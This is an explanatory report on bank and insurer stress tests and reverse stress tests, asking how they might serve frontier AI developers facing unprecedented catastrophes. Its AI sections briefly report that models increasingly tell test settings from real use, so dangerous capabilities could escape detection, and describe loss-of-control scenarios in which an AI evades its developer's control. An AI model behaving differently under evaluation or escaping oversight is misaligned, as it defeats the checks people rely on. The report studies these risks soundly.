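# Stress testing and reverse stress testing for catastrophic scenarios

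## What stress tests, reverse stress tests and likelihood scores are

A stress test estimates what a specified severe event would do to an organisation or a system. A bank might suppose that unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third, and then calculate how much money it would lose. In a reverse stress test, the bank supposes that it has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure. Large international banks began running stress tests on themselves in the early 1990s. After the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors (the public authorities that oversee banks) made stress testing a routine part of regulation.

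Many organisations manage risk by likelihood scoring instead. Staff rate each risk for probability and harm, and deal first with the risks that score highest. The choice of method matters most for disasters that have never happened, because nobody can look up how often they occur. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face several such possible disasters.

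### Why losses threaten a bank

A bank funds its lending mostly with deposits and debts that it must repay. These are its liabilities, and its loans and securities are its assets. Capital is the value of the assets minus the value of the liabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, a primer for members of the US Congress, capital consists mainly of the owners' stake, which is the money shareholders paid in plus the profits the bank kept. Capital is a source of funding rather than a reserve of cash. The bank has no obligation to repay it, so it can shrink without the bank failing to repay a debt. When borrowers default, the assets lose value but the bank still owes its depositors the full amount, so the loss reduces its capital.

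Supervisors judge whether a bank has enough capital by comparing it with the bank's assets, after adjusting those assets for risk. Each type of asset has a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts. In the US rules a Treasury bond has a weight of 0%, most ordinary mortgages 50% and most corporate loans 100%. The strictest common measure counts only common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits:

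CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Take an invented bank with $200 billion of assets.

| Asset | Value ($ billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Corporate loans | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Total | 200 | | 100 |

The bank owes depositors and other creditors $189 billion, which leaves $11 billion of capital. If all of that is CET1, the ratio is 11 ÷ 100, or 11%. This is realistic, since the benchmark for the British banking system in the Bank of England's *The bank capital framework* is also around 11%.

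The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international standards, sets a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5% plus a buffer of 2.5% for all banks. If, for simplicity, we hold risk-weighted assets constant at $100 billion, each $1 billion of losses takes one percentage point, or 100 basis points, off the ratio. A loss of $4 billion uses up all the capital above the buffer, and $6.5 billion brings the bank down to the minimum. A loss of $11 billion, or 5.5% of the bank's assets, leaves it with no capital.

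A bank is in serious trouble well before its capital reaches zero. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US bank whose capital ratio falls below 4.5% may not pay dividends, faces limits on its growth and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. This is why "failure" in a bank's stress test usually means falling below a regulatory minimum.

### One bank, two questions

The simplest way to test the invented bank is sensitivity analysis, which changes one factor, or a few, and holds everything else constant. If house prices fall by 30% and nothing else changes, the bank loses perhaps $1.5 billion on its mortgages and its ratio falls from 11% to 9.5%. The calculation is quick and easy to check, but house prices seldom fall by 30% while the rest of the economy stays the same.

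Scenario analysis changes many factors together. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) requires a scenario to have a coherent and credible narrative, but not to be a forecast. Suppose the same fall in house prices comes with a deep recession in which unemployment doubles and many firms fail. Mortgage losses are now $2.5 billion. Most borrowers who keep their jobs go on paying even if their house loses value, but those who lose their jobs in a falling market can neither pay nor sell the house for enough to clear the debt. The two shocks together therefore cause larger losses than separate calculations would suggest. Corporate loans lose another $4.5 billion and the bank earns $1.5 billion from its other business, leaving a net loss of $5.5 billion and a ratio of 5.5%.

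A stress test of this sort also requires choosing how severe the scenario should be and what the pass mark is. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Stress testing* (2026), describes an adverse scenario as a set of conditions significantly worse than the baseline, or expected, ones, and asks for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible". The Committee calls the pass mark the capital hurdle rate, which supervisors may set at the regulatory minimum or higher. The invented bank passes by one percentage point with a hurdle of 4.5%, but fails on the same losses with a hurdle of 7%, which includes the buffer.

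In 2017 the Basel Committee defined a severe but plausible event as one with a low but non-zero probability. It added that plausibility also depends on whether the parts of the scenario fit together, and that expert judgement can be used where there is no statistical estimate of likelihood. Although banking has long records of defaults and recessions, the Committee now also accepts scenarios with no basis in past events if new vulnerabilities have appeared or the historical data contain no severe crisis.

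The Basel Committee defines a reverse stress test as "the process of assessing a pre-defined adverse outcome for an institution" and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. The outcome might be a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency, or illiquidity, which means running out of cash to meet payments as they fall due. If the outcome for the same invented bank is a CET1 ratio below 4.5%, the bank must have lost more than $6.5 billion.

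A somewhat deeper version of the same recession would push the bank below its minimum, but the bank would learn little from that. It would learn more by looking at who its borrowers are. Suppose $14 billion of the $60 billion in corporate loans went to developers of office buildings in one city. If the bank loses half of that money, it breaches its minimum even though national unemployment and house prices hardly move. The recession scenario would not have revealed this because it applied an average loss rate to all corporate loans.

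The scenarios a bank looks for depend on the outcome it assumes. If it assumes illiquidity instead, the obvious scenario is a run, in which depositors withdraw money faster than the bank can raise it by selling its bonds. The bank's capital ratio might still be 11% when it stops paying.

The stress test gave a result of 5.5% for one recession. The reverse stress test produced a list of scenarios that could lead to one outcome, but the method doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. Neither exercise produced a probability. About two-thirds of the 54 banks that the Basel Committee surveyed in 2016 ran reverse stress tests to supplement their ordinary ones. The Committee counts both exercises as "stress testing", but they answer different questions, so reserving "stress test" for the one that starts with the event is clearer.

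### Scoring risks by likelihood and impact

Likelihood scores are usually set out in a grid called a risk matrix. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risk matrices among the methods for analysing AI risk. The report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, also notes that some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their published safety frameworks. In the small example below, each cell is the likelihood score multiplied by the impact score.

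| Likelihood in a year | Minor harm (1) | Serious harm (2) | Catastrophic harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: above 10% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Occasional: 1% to 10% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rare: below 1% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Evidence can determine where a familiar risk goes on the grid. A bank, for example, can choose the row for card fraud by counting last year's cases and the column by adding up what they cost.

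For a catastrophe without precedent, however, the score depends almost wholly on a guessed probability, and so does the risk's priority for money and attention. People will hardly dispute the column, since anything that could kill thousands of people belongs on the right. Because the event has never happened, most people filling in the grid will call it rare, which puts it in the bottom right-hand cell with a score of 3. But a colleague who agrees about the harm and puts the yearly chance at 2% rather than 0.5% will score it 6, and one who puts it at 12% will score it 9.

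Waiting for data does little to settle the disagreement. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴, which is 98% for a yearly chance of 0.5% and 92% for 2%. Both colleagues would therefore expect four years without a catastrophe, and seeing them gives neither much reason to change their estimate. Those years count somewhat more against the 12% estimate, under which their chance is 60%. The formula also holds only if p stays the same from year to year, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

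Replacing the bands with exact figures doesn't help either, because the expected toll is only as good as the probability used to calculate it. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, a yearly probability of 2% gives an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year, while a probability of one in 100,000 gives one death a year.

Experts also disagree about how likely it is that an AI system could come to operate beyond anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its account of the safety report that some experts consider this implausible, while others find it sufficiently likely.

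### AI catastrophes and the missing loss record

Writers on AI define "catastrophic" differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses it for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and keeps "existential" for those from which humanity could not recover. California's legislators needed a threshold that a court could apply, and set it much lower. Their law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

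Three outcomes matter most for stress testing. The first is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use a model to help them make or release a weapon such as an engineered virus. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The third is the collapse of critical infrastructure such as power, water or payments. California's definition does not list infrastructure separately. Its cyberattack clause could cover an attack that a model carried out on its own, if the damage were large enough, but it leaves out attacks that people direct with a model's help. A developer would have reason to worry about both kinds of attack.

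None of these has happened, so there is no record of past losses from which to calculate a frequency. Some past events partly resemble them. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800 by the count that Hendrycks and colleagues give. An analyst can learn from that attack how such a group behaves, but not how much further it would have got with an expert assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the danger grows in proportion to that number, which they expect AI assistance to multiply. If they are right, the risk is rising, but we still can't calculate a yearly probability because nobody knows what fraction of those people would ever attempt an attack.

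Tests on the models themselves only partly substitute for a record. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Results also go out of date quickly. In the year before their review, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour, so a clean result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Computer Weekly reported that the review found too little evidence to determine when or how loss of control might occur. No record could ever accumulate for the very worst outcomes, because nobody would be able to compile it after the first case.

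This is an acute form of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Stress tests and reverse stress tests look attractive here because they can begin without a probability. Somebody still has to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for, though, and that judgement may depend on the same guessed probability. The methods also come from banking, where there is an agreed measure of damage and a test ends in a capital ratio and a pass mark. A frontier AI developer has no obvious equivalent, and could cause a catastrophe for other people while remaining solvent. The question is whether these methods can still help such developers prepare for catastrophes that have never happened, and whether they do so better than scoring each risk by likelihood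 and impact.

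## How a bank stress test turns a scenario into a loss

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, works out what a severe recession would do to the country's largest banks. Its staff write the scenario, estimate each bank's losses and income, project the bank's CET1 ratio quarter by quarter, and compare the lowest point with the regulatory minimum. The result normally determines how much capital the bank must then hold. The first US test, in 2009, followed much the same steps.

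The 2026 test covered 32 banks, including the U.S. subsidiaries of several foreign ones. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets must take part, though some of the smaller ones do so only every second year.

### Writing the recession

The scenario is mostly a table of numbers. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives quarterly values for 28 variables. Sixteen describe the US economy, and the other twelve describe growth, inflation and exchange rates abroad. In the accompanying narrative, investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk and the prices of risky assets collapse. Households and firms then cut their spending, and a long global recession follows.

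| Variable | Change from the end of 2025 | Quarter in which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up from 4.5% to 10% | third quarter of 2027 |
| GDP | down 4.6% | second quarter of 2027 |
| House prices | down 30% | fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Commercial property prices | down 39% | fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | down 58% | third quarter of 2026 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | down from 4.1% to 2.3% | fourth quarter of 2026 |

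Written guides limit the values staff can choose. One calls for unemployment to reach at least 10% in current conditions. Under others, house prices fall further when they are high relative to incomes, and share prices fall further when they have recently risen. The test therefore becomes harsher after a boom, when banks are most likely to have lent too freely. For several variables the guides give only a range, and the Federal Reserve's board mostly chose values about two-thirds of the way towards the severe end. For commercial property the range was a fall of 30% to 45%, and the board chose 39%.

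A small economic model then sets GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates to fit the path of unemployment. Long-term interest rates and foreign output fall about as much as they did in the 2007–2009 crisis. The scenario's severity therefore depends heavily on past recessions.

A recession unfolds over years, but market prices can collapse in days, so the Federal Reserve adds a sudden market shock for the eight banks with large trading operations. It applies the shock to the positions these banks held on 17 October 2025 and counts the whole loss in the first quarter of the scenario. Each of these banks, and two others that look after securities for clients, must also assume the default of the counterparty whose failure would cost it the most on derivatives and on lending and borrowing securities.

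### From the recession to losses

The Federal Reserve feeds the scenario into its own models, together with detailed data that each bank supplies about its loans and other business. For a group of similar loans, the basic calculation is:

expected loss = amount owed × share of borrowers who default × share of the debt the bank fails to recover

The scenario affects all three terms. Higher unemployment causes more defaults, and lower house prices reduce what the bank recovers when it sells a defaulter's home. The amount owed can also grow, because people in difficulty often draw on their credit cards before they stop paying. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* gives these losses over nine quarters:

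| Type of loan | Losses ($ billion) | Share of loans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 203.0 | 17.1% |
| Commercial and industrial | 158.2 | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 76.5 | 8.8% |
| Other consumer loans | 54.1 | 7.3% |
| First mortgages | 22.5 | 1.5% |
| Home equity loans and second mortgages | 5.5 | 3.2% |
| Other loans | 105.0 | 3.8% |
| Total | 624.9 | 6.9% |

When house prices fall 30%, the banks lose only 1.5% of their first mortgages, because most borrowers keep paying and the bank can sell the homes of those who do not. Credit card debt is not backed by anything the bank can sell, so a bank's loss rate depends greatly on the kinds of loans it makes. Synchrony, which lends heavily on credit cards, loses 20.7% of its loans, while the broker Charles Schwab loses 0.7%.

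Estimates like these depend on long records of how each type of loan performed when unemployment rose or property prices fell. A frontier AI developer has no such records for the harm its models might cause.

Trading losses and counterparty defaults cost the banks another $37 billion, securities $7 billion and various other items $39 billion. This brings total losses to $708 billion. The Federal Reserve sets $719 billion of income against these losses. That income is what remains of interest and fees after subtracting running costs and $211 billion for fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar events. The banks must also set aside about $10 billion more for loans that may still go bad, which leaves a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion.

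Capital falls even though income covers the losses, mostly because much of the loss arrives early while the income accumulates over the whole period. The combined CET1 ratio of the 32 banks starts at 12.8%, falls to 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the projection and is back at 12.7% by the ninth. The fall of 1.6 percentage points amounts to about $200 billion of capital, almost none of which would show up in a comparison of only the starting and final ratios.

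### One bank, quarter by quarter

In its recession scenario, the invented bank from the previous section lost $2.5 billion on its $80 billion of mortgages and $4.5 billion on its $60 billion of corporate loans. Those losses could arise as follows:

- Borrowers default on 12.5% of the mortgages, or $10 billion. The bank fails to recover a quarter of that, which is $2.5 billion.
- Firms default on 15% of the corporate loans, or $9 billion. The bank fails to recover half, which is $4.5 billion.

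With $1.5 billion of income, the bank's ratio fell from 11% to 5.5%, but that calculation treated the whole recession as a single step. The next table spreads the same losses and income over nine quarters, ignoring tax. Because risk-weighted assets stay at $100 billion, capital in billions of dollars is the same number as the CET1 ratio in per cent.

| Quarter | Loan losses ($ billion) | Income before loan losses ($ billion) | Capital ($ billion) and CET1 ratio (%) |
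|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 11.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

The lowest point is 5.1%, in the seventh quarter. The bank stays above the 4.5% minimum by $0.6 billion, rather than the $1 billion estimated in the one-step calculation.

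The invented bank's ratio falls by 5.9 percentage points, far more than the 1.6 points for the real banks taken together. The main reason is its lower income. Over the nine quarters, it earns only 0.75% of its assets, while the real banks earn 3%. Its loan losses are only slightly higher, at 3.5% of assets compared with about 3%. The result of a stress test therefore depends as much on the forecast of income as on the forecast of losses.

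### What the result does to a bank's requirements

All 32 banks stayed above the 4.5% minimum in 2026. First Citizens came closest, with a low point of 6.7%. When every bank passes, the main practical effect of the test comes through the stress capital buffer, an extra amount of capital that each bank must hold on top of the minimum. The ordinary rule is:

stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

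The dividends count as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can never be less than 2.5%. If the invented bank plans to pay $0.4 billion in dividends, its buffer is 11.0 − 5.1 + 0.4, or 6.3%. Adding the minimum of 4.5% gives a total requirement of 10.8%. The bank has passed its test, but its 11% ratio is only 0.2 percentage points, or $0.2 billion, above the requirement. If it falls below the requirement, it can stay open, but the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

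The largest global banks must also meet a surcharge. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), Goldman Sachs has a stress capital buffer of 3.4% and a surcharge of 3.5%, which bring its total requirement to 11.4% when added to the 4.5% minimum. Fourteen of the 33 companies on the list have the lowest possible buffer. If a bank's test result implies a buffer well below that floor, a slightly worse result would not raise its buffer.

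The board did not use the 2026 results to set these requirements. In February it froze the buffers until 2027 so that the public could first comment on the models. Barr (2026), a board member, dissented from that decision in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. He called the frozen levels outdated and wanted buffers that reflected the banks' most recent risks.

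For some banks the difference is large. First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 points in the test, so the ordinary rule would have given it a buffer of at least 4.5%. It instead kept the 2.5% that applies to banks without an earlier result. The freeze can also work against a bank. The ratio of DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American arm, fell by 8.2 points, but its buffer stayed at 11.5%.

In September 2026 the board voted 6–1 to change the rule and average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Averaging makes requirements steadier, but a sudden increase in a bank's risk will take longer to show up fully in its buffer.

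### What the modelling choices hide

The Federal Reserve assumes that each bank's assets stay roughly the same size throughout the recession. A real bank under pressure would probably shrink. Suppose the invented bank, at its low point, had let $20 billion of corporate loans expire without replacing them. Its capital would still be $5.1 billion, but its risk-weighted assets would be $80 billion and its ratio 6.4%. The bank would look safer because it had withdrawn $20 billion of credit from firms. Assuming a constant size prevents a bank from passing by cutting its lending, which suits a test of whether banks could keep lending. But it also means the test does not predict what banks would actually do.

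The test also leaves out most of the ways banks would affect each other. If many of them cut lending at once, more businesses would fail and the recession would deepen. If they all sold the same securities, prices would drop further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warns that when banks and other investors reduce their risks simultaneously, they can cause fire sales and tighter credit for households and companies. In the Federal Reserve's test, house prices fall by 30% however the banks behave, because staff fixed the path in advance. The test does include one link between firms, the default of a large counterparty, but this default is assumed and does not depend on the losses calculated for other firms.

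The test is also limited because it relies on one recession. Interest rates fall in the US scenario, which raises the value of the bonds that banks already own, so a bank whose main weakness was a large holding of long-term bonds would look safer than it is. The market shock for trading positions partly makes up for this because it assumes high inflation and sharply rising interest rates. But it applies only to banks with large trading businesses, and it contradicts the recession that the same banks face elsewhere in the test. Under the new rules, these banks will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, according to 鲍 (Bao) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

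The Bank of England moved interest rates in the opposite direction in its 2025 test. The Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* describes a shock to world trade and energy supplies that raises inflation and pushes the central bank's interest rate to 8%. Unemployment reaches 8.5% and house prices fall by 28%. Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) reports that the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5% to 11% within a year, and that none had to raise capital. The fall of 3.5 percentage points is more than twice the American one, but the difference doesn't show which country's banks are stronger because the scenarios, banks and models all differ. The pass mark was also different. Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* gives it as 6.2%, a lower standard than the Bank had used before.

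Supervisors must also decide whose models to use. In Britain the banks make the first projections, and the Bank of England reviews and adjusts them. A bank knows its own borrowers best, but it has an incentive to project small losses. The Federal Reserve applies its own models uniformly to all banks, which makes the results easier to compare, but the models can miss important differences between banks. In the 2026 results, ten banks have the same loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%. Ten separate groups of customers are unlikely to be equally risky, so the Federal Reserve probably applied a standard rate to most of these banks.

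A shared model can also push every bank's result in the same direction. Between the 2025 and 2026 tests, the banks' loans grew by about 10%, and the assumed falls in share and commercial property prices became steeper. Yet the combined fall in the capital ratio shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 1.6. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* show that higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds added 0.4 points to the fall, while higher interest income reduced it by 0.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different numbers of banks. But part of the extra income came from the models, which project that a bank that has recently earned more interest will also earn more in a recession (Federal Reserve, 2026). A profitable year of rapid lending can therefore improve a bank's result, even if some of the new loans would go bad.

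## How insurers test for disasters that have not happened

An insurer that covers factories against a worldwide cyberattack must set a premium and hold enough capital to pay for an event that may never have happened. A single such event could cost it more than ten ordinary years of claims. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can estimate credit card losses in a recession because millions of people have defaulted on their cards before. Because insurers have to plan without such a record, they are a closer precedent than banks for a company worried about an AI catastrophe.

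Insurers usually estimate how often disasters happen separately from how much each one costs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, describe the simplest model of this kind. The number of events in a period is random, the loss from each event is random too, and the total is the sum of those losses. On average:

expected yearly loss = expected number of events a year × average loss per event

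Without a record of past events, an insurer can't work out how often an event will happen, but it may still be able to estimate the cost. It knows which buildings it covers in a given area and roughly what it would owe if they were destroyed. Most policies also pay only for listed kinds of damage, up to a limit, which restricts the insurer's possible loss even from an event that has never happened, whereas an AI developer has no contract that limits the damage its models could do.

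### Lloyd's list of disasters

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace of syndicates, each of which writes its own policies using capital from investors. Many syndicates may insure property on the same coast, so one storm could cause losses for all of them. Lloyd's therefore uses a set of mandatory scenarios to test both the individual syndicates and the market as a whole.

In *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, Lloyd's lists 11 compulsory scenarios for 2026. Nine are natural disasters, such as a hurricane in Florida, an earthquake in California and a flood in the UK. The other two cover terrorism and cyber risks. Every syndicate must estimate its loss from each of the 11. Lloyd's also has six specialist scenarios, including an aviation collision and a satellite failure, which a syndicate reports only if its loss would exceed a threshold.

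Lloyd's can add up the syndicates' losses because they all work from the same event. It could not do that if each syndicate imagined a different hurricane or only rated hurricanes as a high risk. But a common list can miss the largest danger to an unusual syndicate, so each syndicate must also define two scenarios of its own that could cause it material losses and that the other scenarios do not cover.

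Lloyd's limits how much a syndicate may lose in these scenarios. Before reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), the loss may not exceed 80% of the sum of the syndicate's required capital and expected profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30% of that sum. A hypothetical syndicate with £400 million of required capital and £50 million of expected profit would have limits of £360 million before reinsurance and £135 million after.

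| Florida hurricane | £ million | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from policyholders | 320 | 360 |
| Paid by reinsurers | 200 | |
| Final loss to the syndicate | 120 | 135 |

The syndicate is within both limits. But if its reinsurers paid £180 million instead of £200 million, its final loss would be £140 million, which would exceed the lower limit. A syndicate that expects to exceed a limit must notify Lloyd's in advance.

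The limits do not apply to the two scenarios that syndicates define for themselves, which is an advantage because a limit would tempt syndicates to choose mild scenarios. But Lloyd's has less control over what the syndicates imagine, and for 2027 it has added a written narrative to these returns to capture the descriptions consistently.

Even a familiar peril such as flooding can be hard to model. The Lloyd's Market Association represents firms that manage syndicates, and members of one of its committees discussed problems with running the UK flood scenario in a commercial model, where workarounds meant using less detail. Lloyd's was revising its cyber scenarios in 2026 while keeping the existing ones in use.

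### A fictional attack on Atlanta

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares the cost of very large losses. The US Treasury runs the programme and collects data from insurers. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce the scenario the Treasury wrote for its 2024 data call, a fictional terrorist attack on Atlanta.

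The Treasury specified the date, time and street corner of a hypothetical attack and described the boundaries of the affected area. It asked each insurer for its likely losses from damaged property, interrupted business and claims for injured workers, but not for the probability of the attack.

The exercise is practical because it leaves out the probability of the attack. An insurer has no good way to estimate the chance of a particular attack in Atlanta, but it can search its records for policies inside the boundary. The fictional attack was set on a date before insurers received the request, so they could use the policies actually in force that day. The Treasury can add the insurers' answers together even if the insurers disagree about the threat of terrorism.

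The scenario's precision also limits what the Treasury can learn. An insurer with few customers in central Atlanta would report a small loss even if most of its business were in one district of Chicago. The total also leaves out much of the harm to people. For injured workers, the Treasury allowed insurers to count medical expenses alone, which omits lost wages and payments to the families of the dead. The total also excludes residents without a relevant policy.

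Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this kind of exercise to AI, with one group writing the scenarios and another estimating the losses. They would also have insurers estimate probabilities, which the Treasury avoided.

### Capital for a 1-in-200 year

European and UK rules use a probability to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. *Under Pressure* (2025), the consultancy Hymans Robertson's account of a test of UK life insurers, describes the British standard as enough capital for a 1-in-200 stress over one year. This means the chance that losses exceed the required capital within the year should be no more than 0.5%. The European Union's Solvency II rules set the same standard.

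If each year is independent, the chance of at least one 1-in-200 year in a decade is about 5%.

Suppose an insurer simulates 10,000 possible years and ranks them by loss. It must hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. Since 10,000 divided by 200 is 50, this is roughly the loss in the 50th worst year, which is £300 million. The insurer then realises that it has left out a kind of cyberattack that has never happened and would cost it £900 million. The extra capital it needs depends on how likely it thinks the attack is.

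| Assumed yearly chance of the attack | Simulated years with the attack | Required capital (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack left out | 0 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 310 |
| 1% | 100 | 900 |

At a probability of 0.1%, the ten years with an attack move to the top of the ranking. The year that was 40th worst becomes the 50th, so the requirement rises only slightly, to £310 million. It would still be £310 million if the attack cost £9 billion, because the standard ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. At 1%, the attack sets the requirement, which triples. The insurer has no data to choose between the two probabilities, so here the standard has the same weakness as a likelihood score.

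Insurers must therefore also carry out their own risk and solvency assessment, judging how much capital their particular business needs. The Bank of England expects them to include reverse stress tests. If the invented insurer has £500 million of capital, it can look for any event that would cost it more than that without first guessing how likely the event is. The £900 million cyberattack is one such event. Another might be an ordinary hurricane followed by the collapse of the reinsurer that had promised to pay most of the claims. The insurer could respond by selling less cyber cover or buying reinsurance from more companies, even if neither event changed its 1-in-200 figure.

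Some tests combine a probability with a scenario. In its 2026 liquidity test, Lloyd's required each syndicate to assume either a 1-in-200-year US windstorm or its own most severe cash shortage, together with a fall in the value of its investments and late payments from reinsurers. The 1-in-200 figure applies only to the storm. The chance of everything happening together is lower, and how much lower depends on how far such a storm would cause the other problems.

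Supervisors are more cautious with results that have less of a track record. Hymans Robertson explain that in the UK's 2025 test of life insurers, the regulator published each firm's result for the core scenario, but only industry totals for two emerging risks that were harder to assess consistently.

### Three weeks of disasters

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a stress test in which it told insurers about simulated disasters in stages over three weeks. In an ordinary stress test, firms receive the whole scenario at the start. Here, insurers had to revise their loss estimates and decide how to respond as they learned more. The Lloyd's Market Association likened the exercise to a "fire drill" rather than a check on the insurers' models.

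The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) invited 25 insurers, including Lloyd's, to take part in a stress test. Together they accounted for more than 80% of the general insurance market the PRA regulates. General insurance includes property and liability cover but not life insurance. The PRA wanted to measure the insurers' solvency and access to cash, see whether their management actions would work, and inform its own response to a market-wide crisis.

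One stress test scenario combined a fall in financial markets with a ransomware attack on manufacturers and a series of natural disasters. Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, list the disasters as an earthquake on the US West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a UK windstorm and floods in Europe.

The PRA published its findings on 23 November 2026. No insurer fell below its capital requirement, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The fall in financial markets reduced the insurers' combined capital more than any other event did, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. That is a loss of about 14% of their capital if the requirement itself did not change.

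Reinsurance covered about 72% of the losses from the insured events, leaving insurers to pay about £28 of every £100 in claims. If reinsurers paid a tenth less than they owed, the insurers' share would rise to £35.20, about a quarter more. The risk was well spread across the industry, since no reinsurer was responsible for more than 10% of the gross losses from any one event. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same corporate group, and it was unclear how much each would receive if several of those companies suffered losses at once.

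The ransomware results are the most relevant to AI. Ransomware claims were fairly small before reinsurance, but losses after reinsurance were in the same range as those from the natural disasters, so reinsurers must have covered a smaller share of the ransomware claims. The insurers also differed considerably in how they estimated cyber losses. They relied heavily on expert judgement, and several struggled to find out which technology and suppliers their customers depended on. The PRA had specified the event, but its cost was still uncertain. An AI developer would have the same difficulty estimating losses in a scenario where its model disrupted thousands of companies whose systems it knew little about.

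Without taking action, most insurers would have exceeded their internal risk limits. They planned to raise capital, borrow, hold back dividends or get help from their parent companies. Some of this help was contractual, but some was at the parent's discretion, and the PRA did not test whether parents could still afford it in the same crisis. The insurers that handled the exercise best brought in relevant specialists early, made clear who was responsible for what, and changed their assumptions as new information arrived.

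Insurers complained about the test. Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, told Reuters that so many disasters in such a short time were very unlikely, and that regulators could draw only limited policy conclusions from the results. Her point is a reason not to use the losses to set capital requirements, but it is a weaker objection to a test of crisis management, which needs to put people under pressure. Seers and Tinson report that some firms had to cancel staff leave and find technical experts at short notice. This was a burden, but it was also evidence about how ready the firms were, especially since they knew the month in advance and could attend preparatory workshops, which a real crisis would not allow.

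The PRA does not plan to run another general insurance stress test before 2029. KPMG, which advises insurers, thinks the live element is too demanding to repeat in every round.

### AI exclusions and uninsured harm

None of the events Lloyd's names in its 2026 scenarios is specifically about AI, although its cyber scenarios could overlap with an AI-assisted attack. A syndicate could make an AI catastrophe one of the two scenarios it defines itself. The known events in the PRA's test did not include an AI catastrophe either, so neither exercise has produced a public loss figure for one. In October 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reported that the Bank might test how AI could disrupt finance. Such a test would cover only part of the problem, since an engineered virus could kill many people without starting in the financial system.

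Some insurers have moved to limit what they would owe. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers have good reason to be wary, because thousands of customers may use the same model and one fault could lead them all to claim at once. But exclusions leave businesses less sure of what their policies cover, a concern the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh raised in October 2026.

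Excluding a risk from its policies improves an insurer's stress test result but doesn't reduce the harm a disaster would cause. Suppose a faulty AI model shuts down companies across a country and causes £50 billion of damage. The figures below are invented, except for the 72% paid by reinsurers, which comes from the PRA's test.

| What the figure counts | £ billion |
|---|---|
| All financial damage | 50 |
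| Damage that policies would cover without AI exclusions | 10 |
| Damage still covered after AI exclusions | 6 |
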